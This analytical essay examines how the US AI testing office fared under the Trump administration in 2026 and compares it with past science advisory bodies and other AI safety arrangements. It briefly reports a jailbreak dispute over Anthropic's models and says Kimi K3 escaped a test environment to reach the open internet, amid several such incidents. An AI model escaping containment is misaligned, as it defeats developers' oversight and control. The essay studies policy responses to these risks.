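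A draft from May had allowed 90 days of early access, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order rules out any compulsory license. It does not mention CAISI, though the agencies in charge must consult the director of NIST. It also does not contain the word "safety" or any counterpart to the parts of Biden's order on discrimination and workers' rights. Another directive that month, on military and intelligence systems, called for AI that is "robust, steerable, controllable", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). That phrase resembles the language of safety researchers, but the directive covers only the government's own systems.

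### Ten days later

The voluntary system faced its first test almost immediately. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, worried that people could "jailbreak" Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, by tricking them into ignoring their safeguards. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so it had little reason to invent a problem, although it also sells its own models. On Friday night the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign access, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone.

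Officials and Anthropic disagree about almost everything else. An official told Axios, in *They screwed us*, that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the models anyway. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable's release. A couple of weeks earlier, the administration had threatened export controls because a foreign telecom company with access to Mythos had ties to the Chinese Communist Party. According to a source close to Anthropic, the company didn't need the threat to end that access.

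The models became available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Biden's order had required only reports, and his government never took a model off the market. The Trump administration, whose AI adviser David Sacks had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, thus ended up with a stricter policy than the Biden order it had revoked.

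Officials made that decision with little help from their own testers. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and officials briefed CAISI's director on its abilities, but Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little effect on the outcome. Politico counted seven officials in the early discussions, and the director was not among them. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong" (quoted in Mitchell 2026, *SCOOP*). That is the company's account, and strong safeguards can still fail, since it may be impossible to build a model that resists every jailbreak. But this was a technical dispute about how serious one flaw was, and the government employed people who could have helped settle it.

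Party affiliation also became an issue in the dispute. After Jassy's call, Anthropic brought in a cybersecurity expert to support its side. The expert's politics had no bearing on whether the jailbreak worked, but Axios reports that administration officials regarded the expert as a "radical Democrat". It did not help that Chris Krebs, the former CISA director whom Trump had fired, praised the choice.

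### What happened to the testers

In April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. He held the job for four days.

There are two accounts of why the department dropped Burns. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports, citing department sources, that he was still going through the hiring formalities when the department picked someone else. An official thanked him and said it had decided to move in a different direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. The accounts do not flatly contradict each other, since the White House could have told the department to pick someone else. The department never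 said what was wrong with its original choice.

There was a reasonable case against Burns, who would have been testing the products of two former employers. The usual remedy is to keep such a person out of decisions about those companies, as the EPA did for decades with scientists who held its grants. The department did not publicly raise this conflict, and nobody is reported to have questioned his technical judgment. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. His appointment fits the ally principle, although he was also qualified.

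In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while they put the new order into effect. The Wall Street Journal's account, summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, links the instruction to fears that people could use models like Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A detailed report on what a model can break into may help attackers, which is a good reason to leave out some details, but publishing nothing also keeps the findings from the companies and hospitals that have to defend themselves.

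The objections came from both parties. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish wherever possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He praised its reports on security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models and called its staff a trusted resource for American companies. Budd was defending an office that Biden had founded, which he might have found harder if its name still included the word "safety". In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) asked Lutnick to justify the halt and the changes of director. Khanna also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda in Chinese models, although Trump's AI plan had called for them.

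The halt had at least one exception. On July 23, CAISI and the British institute published a joint test of Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of "The Last Ones", compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. A report that a Chinese model trails its American rivals suits the administration better than a list of an American model's dangers. It may also have been safer to publish because K3's abilities were weaker.

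Fall resigned on July 20, after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Scoop*, 2026), though the department's April announcement had called him "the next Director", with no such qualification in the passage Mitchell quotes. Nobody gave a reason for the resignation (Collins, 2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*). Khanna's letter says in one place that Fall resigned and in another that he was "ousted", but the public evidence supports only the resignation. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it still had not done so in November.

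The third name came from Trump's wish to call AI "super intelligence". In October the State Department told its staff to use the term in emails, speeches and official titles, as DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*. By then the testing office was called CAISSI. The change of supervisors reveals much more about the office than the new name does. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three senior CAISSI officials would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

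Critics fear that political staff will soften or bury the findings. Others think that an office closer to the president will get more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen. CAISI had little influence in June partly because it sat two levels down in the Commerce Department while the White House made the decision. An adviser inside the White House is more likely to hear about a decision in time, but has less freedom to publish a finding that the president dislikes. The outcome depends largely on whether the center's staff can publish, and for now they mostly cannot.

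### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, which had employed Burns, was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for "any lawful purpose". In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. This designation lets officials keep a supplier's products out of military systems, usually to stop foreign adversaries from sabotaging them. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* describes the effect as a blacklisting.

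Anthropic challenged two designations that the government had made under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, with the majority accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models made it a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November. Both rulings can hold because they concern separate designations. Officials can also act against a supplier out of both worry and anger.

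The Pentagon's supply-chain designation resembles the loss of Oppenheimer's clearance. The government could have stopped consulting Oppenheimer, and the Pentagon could have bought its AI from another company. In both cases officials instead chose measures that also restricted people who still wanted to work with the excluded party. They treated a disagreement as a question of trust, so they never had to show that the other side was wrong. Whether AI is reliable enough to choose targets without a human is at least partly a factual question, and the designation does not answer it.

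The differences matter as much as the similarities. Anthropic was a supplier rather than an adviser, and it was refusing to sell for certain purposes. Its refusal was closer to Wiener's refusal to give Boeing his paper, though Wiener faced no penalty. The Pentagon also had a better case than the Atomic Energy Commission did in 1954. A commander who depends on a system needs to know that its maker won't restrict it in the middle of a war, and a physicist who opposes a bomb has no comparable power to disable it.

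Oppenheimer's knowledge went out of date once he lost his clearance, but Anthropic builds the models in question, so it knows more about them than the officials who excluded it. There was also no "blank wall" between the company and the government. In April, two months after Hegseth's declaration, Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, and the White House led the effort to repair relations before the quarrel in June. Anthropic could also go to court, and it had two rulings within about seven months, one of them in its favor. Oppenheimer's case never reached a judge, and courts have seldom reviewed the substance of clearance decisions since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling.

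### Who changed the administration's mind?

Safety advisers had warned since 2023 that AI models would learn to hack, but the Trump administration took little notice until a model did. The timing suggests that this event, rather than the warnings, changed the administration's position. Trump's officials had promoted fast development for 15 months. Within a month of the Mythos announcement, they were considering whether to check new models before release, and within two months Trump had signed the order.

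The order gave the key decision to the director of the NSA and was, in the Journal's account, a victory for Bessent and Cairncross. The "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that Trump announced on October 4, has a similar membership. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Bessent as members, and *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (ABC News, 2026) adds the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. None of them made their name in AI safety, and Trump described the group's main purpose as keeping America in the lead.

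The advisers of 2023 had built much of what officials used to respond to Mythos. The British institute's tests gave the clearest independent measure of how capable the model was. Because of the American agreements of 2024, the government already had a way to get models before release and people who knew how to test them. Even Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back fits what safety advisers had long asked of developers. If the institute had closed in 2025, the administration would probably still have reacted to Mythos, because Anthropic itself had announced the danger, but it would have had to start from nothing.

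This also fits the theory of perceived bias, which holds that suspicion matters least for claims others can check. The new administration distrusted the people who made the 2023 forecasts, but the 2026 results were the kind the NSA could check itself, and it was reportedly using the model.

A less flattering explanation is that security officials wanted early access for their own purposes. A model that finds flaws in software is valuable to an agency that breaks into foreign networks, and a 30-day head start would be useful even if nobody worried about safety. The order mentions only defense, and the flaws it aims to fix are real. But some officials may have supported early access without being persuaded by any safety argument.

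### The advisers and their claims

The Trump administration answered the case for testing models before release only after Trump had revoked Biden's order. DeepSeek's success that month was new evidence only about the harm of slowing American companies down, and voluntary tests slow them very little. The later removals weren't based on the merits either, and the official account of Burns's replacement contains no criticism of his work.

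The claims have done better than the people who made them, though not all of them equally.

| Claim of the safety advisers | Evidence by late 2026 | Government policy by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models will become dangerous hackers | Strong: at least four public models have completed "The Last Ones" | Accepted |
| The government should test models before release | Hacking tests now measure a danger that was a forecast in 2023 | Accepted, as a voluntary arrangement under security agencies |
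| Models may escape their makers' control | Growing: several reported incidents | A voluntary accord among companies |

The claim about control has had the weakest response. According to Khanna's letter, Kimi K3 escaped a test environment and reached the open internet in August 2026. After other similar reports, Trump asked the leading companies in September for "tremendous self-policing". His administration has not explained how it will check that they comply.

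Kelly left, Burns lost the director's job almost as soon as he got it, and the office has no permanent director. But in July 2026, 18 months into Trump's term, Christiano, one of the best-known AI safety researchers, was still its head of AI safety, and the staff were still testing models. They still had much of their access to information, but had lost most of their control over reports and their public audience.

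That loss makes the third question harder to answer from now on, because the answer depends on evidence that outsiders can examine. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in November. The benchmark is classified, so if the NSA's director decides that a model falls below the threshold, an outside scientist who disagrees may not be able to find out what the test was or how the model scored.

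## Which advisory arrangements outlast a government

The US government's AI testing office and its staff kept working after a change of president, but the office lost most of its freedom to publish. How an advisory body fares under a new government depends partly on how it was created, because that determines who can end it and how many people have to agree. A president can dissolve a committee that an earlier president set up, but ending a body that Congress created by law should take another law.

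A law establishing an advisory body protects it less than one might expect. President Nixon closed the President's Science Advisory Committee, which no law had established, in 1973. In 1995 Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment without repealing the law that had created it.

### The President's Science Advisory Committee

President Eisenhower brought a committee of outside scientists, most of them physicists, into the White House in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Government agencies tend to recommend their own projects, and the committee gave the president a second opinion, according to *Advice and Dissent*, a 1974 book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel. Several hundred scientists sat on its specialized panels. From 1962, a small White House staff, the Office of Science and Technology, did the full-time work.

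In 1969 Nixon sought a second opinion on the supersonic transport, an airliner that the government was paying Boeing to develop. Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, chaired the review panel. It recommended ending the funding, and the White House withheld its report. In April 1970 Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, wrote to Congressman Henry Reuss that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that the report was "highly critical" of the plane. *Advice and Dissent* concludes that DuBridge meant to deceive Reuss. Garwin testified against the plane as a private citizen, and Congress ended the funding in 1971. The White House released the report that summer, after environmentalists had sued for it.

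Missile defense caused a bigger quarrel. In March 1968 Garwin and Hans Bethe had argued in *Scientific American* that an attacker could defeat missile defenses cheaply, for example with decoys. In *My Seven Decades of Science “Advising”*, Garwin describes the article as a public summary of the physics from their work on the committee's panels. A president could reasonably dislike its publication, since both men owed some of their standing on the subject to confidential work for the White House.

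When Nixon asked for money for the Safeguard missile defense system in 1969, he made it known that he relied on the Defense Department for technical judgments. Former committee members and former science advisers criticized the plan in Congress, as Stever (2002) recounts in his memoir *In War and Peace*. One senator said he could not find any former presidential science adviser who supported it. That August the Senate came within one vote of stopping Safeguard.

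The missile critics did get an answer on the merits. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that they had underestimated the threat to American missile silos, and in 1971 a professional society of operations researchers found errors in some of their calculations. The critics came out better on the practical question, since the Army shut down the only Safeguard site in 1976, less than a year after it began operating. By then, though, a treaty with the Soviet Union had limited such systems to very few missiles.

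None of this appeared in the official explanation when the White House announced the end of the committee and its staff office on January 26, 1973. William Baker, a Bell Laboratories executive who led a group of scientists supporting Nixon's re-election, said that the office had been a success and that government agencies had become skilled enough to coordinate their own research, according to Physics Today's *White House science advice rerouted through new channels*. Those agencies included the ones whose proposals the committee was supposed to check. The Federation of American Scientists attributed the closure to the committee's habit of "calling the shots as they see them".

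Guyford Stever, who directed the National Science Foundation and inherited much of the committee's work, thinks the committee's decline had more causes than missile defense. In the 1950s the scientists had almost no rivals in the White House on national security. Under President Kennedy the National Security Council's staff grew and took over that work, and the science advisers moved on to subjects such as food and the environment, where physics could answer fewer of the questions. They then lost the trust of President Johnson's staff over the Vietnam War. The committee was already weak by the fall of 1972, when its members arrived for a meeting about improving relations with the president. As he left, the physicist Luis Alvarez told Stever that they had been fired.

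Nixon could end the committee on his own because no law required the president to have one. Congress had accepted the plan that set up the staff office, so he had to submit another plan to abolish it. Congress had 60 days to object but let the plan through. Stever was "close to shock" at how little anyone said, and quotes a congressman who told him, "I guess the president can organize his White House any way he wants."

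Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee just after winning re-election, and a fellow Republican had founded it, so a change of party doesn't explain its end. Like David Nutt's dismissal in Britain, the abolition followed public disagreement with a government that stayed in office. Some scientists saw advantages in the new arrangement. One former member told Physics Today that Stever would now report to Treasury Secretary George Shultz, who had real power over civilian research. Advice on weapons went to the National Security Council and the Defense Department, which had proposed the antiballistic missile system.

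Congress repaired part of the damage in 1976 with a law that created the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The office still exists, but a president can ignore it. It had no confirmed director for almost two years after Trump took office in 2017. Presidents have also had a new council of outside science advisers since 1990. Because the council rests on executive orders, each president chooses its members, and in 2025 Trump made David Sacks a co-chairman.

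### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 as its own source of scientific advice because it had to take too much on trust from the executive branch. During the debate, Representative Chuck Mosher, an Ohio Republican, said that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned". A board of senators and representatives, with equal numbers from each party, oversaw the office. By 1995 it had produced about 750 reports, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

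Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising to make government smaller. The Office of Technology Assessment cost $22 million a year, and closing it helped keep a pledge to cut congressional staff, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* reports that a Senate Republican committee argued the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the office's duties.

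The office was established by law and had a bipartisan board and supporters in the new majority. Its Republican chairman, Amo Houghton, fought for it, and in closing documents archived by FAS, the office thanked members of both parties for amendments to save its funding. The amendments failed, and the 1996 budget contained only enough money to close the office.

The office's critics had some fair complaints. Reports often arrived too late to affect a vote, and some members thought them expensive, biased or useful only to a few committees. Some Republicans remembered a 1984 paper, written for the office by the physicist Ashton Carter, which doubted that President Reagan's missile defense program could protect the population. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper, and the office refused after outside experts reviewed it. That dispute was eleven years old by 1995 and was probably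 a minor reason for closing the office, at most.

The claim that other bodies could do the work is the easiest to test. In 2002 Congress asked its auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to take on technology assessment, and they completed 16 assessments by 2019, or about one a year. The Office of Technology Assessment had produced 750 documents, but these include short papers and workshop proceedings, so the two counts are not strictly comparable. Even if only one in ten was a full assessment, that office produced more than three a year. In 2019 the GAO opened a larger science office, with plans to grow from 49 analysts to 140, partly replacing the office Congress had closed about a quarter of a century earlier.

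The 1972 law is still on the books, so reviving the office would take only an appropriation. The House of Representatives voted for $6 million in 2019, but the final bill did not include the money. A law can therefore keep a body in existence without giving it a budget. It also doesn't guarantee who the members will be, as the 2025 change in the vaccine committee's membership showed, or that anyone will listen to them.

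### How often governments end agencies

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, tested the common belief that government agencies live forever. He found that 251 of the 426 agencies the US government created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the close of that period. That is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, though Lewis's article gives 62%. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman had earlier found that only 27 of the federal agencies that existed in 1923 had gone by 1973, but his method missed any agency that began and ended between those dates, so it counted mostly survivors.

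Lewis then estimated the hazard rate, the chance that an agency still alive in a given year ends in that year, and compared agencies in different political conditions:

- Agencies that Congress had created by law were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.
- When the president came from a different party than the president in office at an agency's creation, its risk was about 67% higher.
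- When one party held both the presidency and Congress, the risk was about twice as high as under divided government.

An agency is most at risk when its opponents control both the presidency and Congress. Lewis puts the combined increase in risk at 236%, apparently by adding separate percentages, but effects in this kind of model multiply. His coefficients imply that an agency facing a president and Congress of the other party is about 2.8 times as likely to end in a given year as one whose founders' party still controls both.

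One of his examples, the Agriculture Department's Bureau of Agricultural Economics, was effectively an advisory office. It annoyed members of Congress with its forecasts of cotton prices, and Southern conservatives with a survey that touched on race in Mississippi. Eisenhower's agriculture secretary abolished the bureau soon after taking office and split its work between two other agencies.

These figures probably understate the risk for committees whose only job was to advise, because Lewis excluded them and they tend to be small and have few beneficiaries. He also counted an agency as ended if its name, place and functions all changed, even when much of the staff carried on. A new name alone did not count, so the AI testing office would still count as surviving under his rules.

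Politicians also cut the budgets of bodies they don't close. The political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell found that federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003 were more likely to shrink or end when the party makeup of Congress had moved away from that of the Congress that enacted them. Advisory bodies that depend on an annual budget, as the Office of Technology Assessment did, may face the same risk.

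British evidence suggests that poor performance does not explain these endings. Between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had created, and agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to be closed. The replacements performed no better. Financial independence gave agencies some protection.

### What the advisory committee law can do

The Federal Advisory Committee Act sets rules on balanced membership, public meetings and open records for almost any committee, panel or task force that advises the president or a federal agency. The official who appoints a committee must also not inappropriately influence it, according to IFLScience's *RFK Jr's Child Vaccine Policy Changes And Anti-Vaccine Advisory Panel Blocked*. A committee's charter expires after two years unless the government renews it or Congress has provided otherwise.

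Judges have recently enforced the law against the Energy Department's climate group and the remade vaccine committee, with different results. In the climate case, the court found that releasing the records had repaired the harm, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. A lawyer on the winning side said the records showed political appointees passing instructions to the group's researchers, according to Friedman. But the records came out after the government had already used the group's report.

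The vaccine ruling went much further and suspended the members. The plaintiffs could show the harm they needed to bring that claim because Kennedy had removed their organizations from the new committee's work groups, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee and Changes to* (2026). If he had left the organizations in place, the suit would have been harder to win. The order is also fragile. At the appeal hearing in October 2026, one judge said he could not tell what legal authority it rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. The government's lawyer told the court that Kennedy was reluctant to appoint anyone else in case a judge blocked them too, as Raymond reports.

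The law can expose a rigged committee, and sometimes stop it, but it cannot make an official consult a good one. It also does not apply to groups made up entirely of federal employees, which excludes the AI testing office and apparently Trump's "Super Intelligence Force", since its announced members are all officials. These groups can advise in private, with whatever balance of views the president likes.

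### AI safety arrangements compared

Arrangements for AI safety advice differ just as widely in what it takes to end them. The table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest to end.

| Arrangement | Who can end it | How fast | Test so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive order | The president | A day | Trump revoked Biden's on his first day |
| Voluntary agreements with AI companies | Either side | Days | The 2024 agreements outlasted Biden, with new terms |
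| US testing office, with no law of its own | The commerce secretary or the White House | Days to weeks | Still open, under its third name, publishing little |
| International AI Safety Report | The governments that sponsor it | Before the next edition | Continued without American backing |
| State laws (California, New York) | The state, Congress or a court | Months to years | The Senate rejected a federal override in 2025 |
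| Technical standards | The standards body | Years | Trump's AI plan ordered changes to the main American one |
| EU AI Act | EU governments and Parliament, on a Commission proposal | Years | Commission proposed delaying parts of it |

Advisory arrangements created by executive order are the easiest to end because a president can revoke them without anyone's consent. Trump's order of June 2026, which set up early access to powerful AI models, is as easy to revoke as the one it replaced.

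The companies' agreements to let the government test their models have lasted better than their weak legal standing would suggest. The companies got free testing by people with government knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and the government got an early look at new models, so neither had much reason to stop. The agreements would be less likely to survive if a company or a president lost interest, since the government could end them by not asking for the next model.

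Like the American office, Britain's testing institute began without a law of its own. Labour promised in 2024 to give it one but had not done so by the time it renamed the institute. The institute still kept its funding and access. Agreement between the parties protected it better than a statute would have, but an office that depends on such agreement has no other protection when the agreement ends.

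The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, leads roughly 100 experts who summarize the research on what AI can do and the risks it poses. The first full report appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The United States did not endorse the second, but Bengio's team published it anyway. No single government can block a report like this, much as the climate panel kept its findings after the United States helped to replace its chairman. But the report makes no recommendations, and Bengio's team has no power to see unreleased models and depends on the British institute for staff support.

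California's SB 53 is an example of advice working as it should, because its supporters lost an argument over an earlier bill, changed their proposal and won. After Governor Newsom vetoed the earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he asked a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to suggest something better. In June 2025 they recommended more openness from AI companies, protection for whistleblowers and reporting of dangerous incidents. Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 along those lines, without the shutdown requirement and broad liability that critics had attacked, and Newsom signed it that September. Large developers must publish and follow safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

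New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's. The act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. It takes effect in January 2027, so it is still untested.

Standards are hard to abolish because many organizations write them and many more adopt them. International bodies work by votes among national members, so a new American government controls only one vote. A government has more say over its own standards. NIST, the US standards agency, published a voluntary guide to managing AI risks in 2023, and the Trump administration used its July 2025 AI plan to direct the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity programs and climate change, though the guide as a whole survived. Standards also take a long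 time to write, and the committees writing those for the EU AI Act missed their deadlines.

The EU's law is the hardest to end. Amending it takes a proposal from the European Commission, a majority in the European Parliament and the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. No single election can change all three. The law also gives experts a formal role. A scientific panel can alert the Commission's AI office to a dangerous model, and the office can then demand information or test the model. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to 16 months, partly because the standards were late. The proposal kept the main safety duties for the most powerful models.

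American testers see the leading models before release, but their office is one of the easiest arrangements in the ranking to end or silence. The EU's panel is much better protected, though most of the companies it needs to understand are on another continent.

### Washington and the states

State laws are the main American arrangement that a president cannot cancel. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and allowed agencies to withhold some federal infrastructure money from states that kept them (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026, *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*). Such an order can make a state law expensive to keep, but only Congress or a court can override the law.

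Denford and colleagues sorted 385 state AI bills by the kind of state that proposed them. Richer, younger and more Democratic states introduced the most, and Republican-leaning states and poorer states with older populations introduced the fewest. The researchers conclude that some states lack the money and staff to regulate AI and others do not want to. Their study mainly counts bills introduced, which is weak evidence of how strong or lasting the resulting laws are. Texas, under a Republican governor, also passed an AI law in 2025. But if the best-protected American rules come mostly from Democratic states, they may reinforce the association with one party that makes federal advice easier to dismiss.

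A federal law could put similar rules in force everywhere, and the draft by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte offered that in exchange for limits on what states could do. Opponents of two state laws have to defeat them separately, in states where they may have little support. If one federal law replaced both, a later Congress could stop funding its enforcement without repealing it, much as Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment without repealing the law that created it. The states would then no longer be free to fill the gap. A safer bargain would return the power to the states if federal enforcement stopped.

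### A law for the testing office

In 2024, Senate and House committees approved bills to establish the testing office in law, with support from both parties, but neither became law before Trump took office. By Lewis's estimate, a law would roughly halve the chance of the office closing. The office has stayed open, however, and a law that only confirmed its existence would not have kept Collin Burns in the director's job or stopped officials from halting its reports.

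A more useful law would require the office to publish its findings within a set time unless a named official explains in writing why a detail is dangerous. It could also give the director a fixed term that does not begin and end with the president's. Congress would have to keep funding the office, and a fee on the companies might be steadier than an annual budget. In the British data, agencies with their own income appear somewhat safer. But fees would make the testers depend on the companies they test, and the steadier funding isn't worth that if the companies can threaten to leave.

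The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections changes some of this, because one party will no longer control the presidency and both houses when the new Congress meets in January 2027. The agencies Lewis studied faced about half the risk of ending under divided government. Democrats will find it easier to block a federal override of state laws, and can use spending bills to ask for money for the testing office or for publication of its reports.

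They cannot do much more without the president, who can veto a bill. Trump will also control the executive order, the agreements and the staff of the testing office until January 2029. Senator Ted Budd's letter suggests that some Republicans would support a law on publication. A bill that looked like a Democratic attack on the administration would probably lose their support.

### How far the older cases apply

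*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear weapons for lessons about AI. Critics of the comparison point out that private companies lead AI development, software is much harder to track than uranium, and the technology changes faster than institutions do. Governments also have no shared view of the danger of AI, whereas Hiroshima had given them one about the bomb. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful, partly as a warning about what will not work. For example, many of the works discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, and most of those stress how badly the model fits.

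The role of private companies matters most for advisers. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the firms that a safety law would regulate. If a government excludes them, they can keep working on their subject, which Oppenheimer could not, but the government has better reason to discount their advice because their employers gain or lose by it. Nixon's committee was useful because it could check an agency that was promoting its own project. Companies are now promoting their own projects, and the government needs independent people to check them. Without access to the models, those people could warn only in general terms, like Norbert Wiener.

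Evidence about AI arrives in months. Climate scientists waited decades for temperatures to confirm their forecasts, but it took only about three years for measurements to confirm the warning that AI models would become dangerous hackers. Sidelined advisers may therefore see their claims confirmed under the government that ignored them, as happened in 2026. Speed also makes the old complaint about late reports more serious, because a full assessment that takes 18 months would describe models that nobody uses any more. The arrangements that are hardest to end are often also the hardest to update. A legal threshold such as 10^26 calculations, for example, may soon catch too many models or miss the dangerous ones.

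A government that wants AI for defense will keep consulting some experts whatever their politics, so advice on hacking and weapons is unlikely to disappear altogether. But that advice may move to places where outsiders cannot see it. In 1973 the science office's national security work went to the Pentagon and the National Security Council. The order of June 2026 likewise left it to the NSA's director to decide which AI models to test. Security agencies also have no special reason to study whether a model might escape its makers' control.

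Hatz also relays a warning that there are few historical cases and no way to rerun them with one thing changed. That limitation applies to every comparison here.

### The case for easy reversal

Some people would object to an advisory arrangement that outlasts a government. Voters choose a government partly to undo what the last one did, and the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. If Biden had been able to protect the order from his successor, he would have taken that choice away from the people who voted against it.

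Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, raises the same concern about whole agencies. Congress often shields agencies from the president's control. If the shielded agencies also last longer, each president may inherit more offices that do not answer to anyone voters can remove. Lewis calls the possible effect on a president's ability to manage the government "potentially fatal".

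Expert bodies can also be wrong for a long time, and a body with a guaranteed future has less reason to notice its mistakes. Sunset laws, which end a program on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, are one remedy. Colorado passed the first in 1976, and 36 states had some version by 1982, but *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002) describes the states' experience as mixed. A sunset date suits AI rules better than most, because a rule written in 2026 may be outdated by 2030.

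The democratic argument is stronger for decisions, and for the people who advise on them, than for measurements, since a voter who wants less regulation of AI has no obvious reason to want to know less about what a model can do. The argument also assumes that the public can see what a government is reversing. Anyone could read Biden's order and the platform that promised to repeal it, but the testers' reports stopped without a vote, and voters can no longer read the findings that might have helped them judge whether stopping the reports was wise.

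A later president could restore a revoked order in a day, but not the experience of a testing office that had lost its staff. To keep both democratic control and a record of the evidence, a legislature could set the rules to expire unless renewed, fund the testing office separately, and require the office to publish its findings before each renewal vote.
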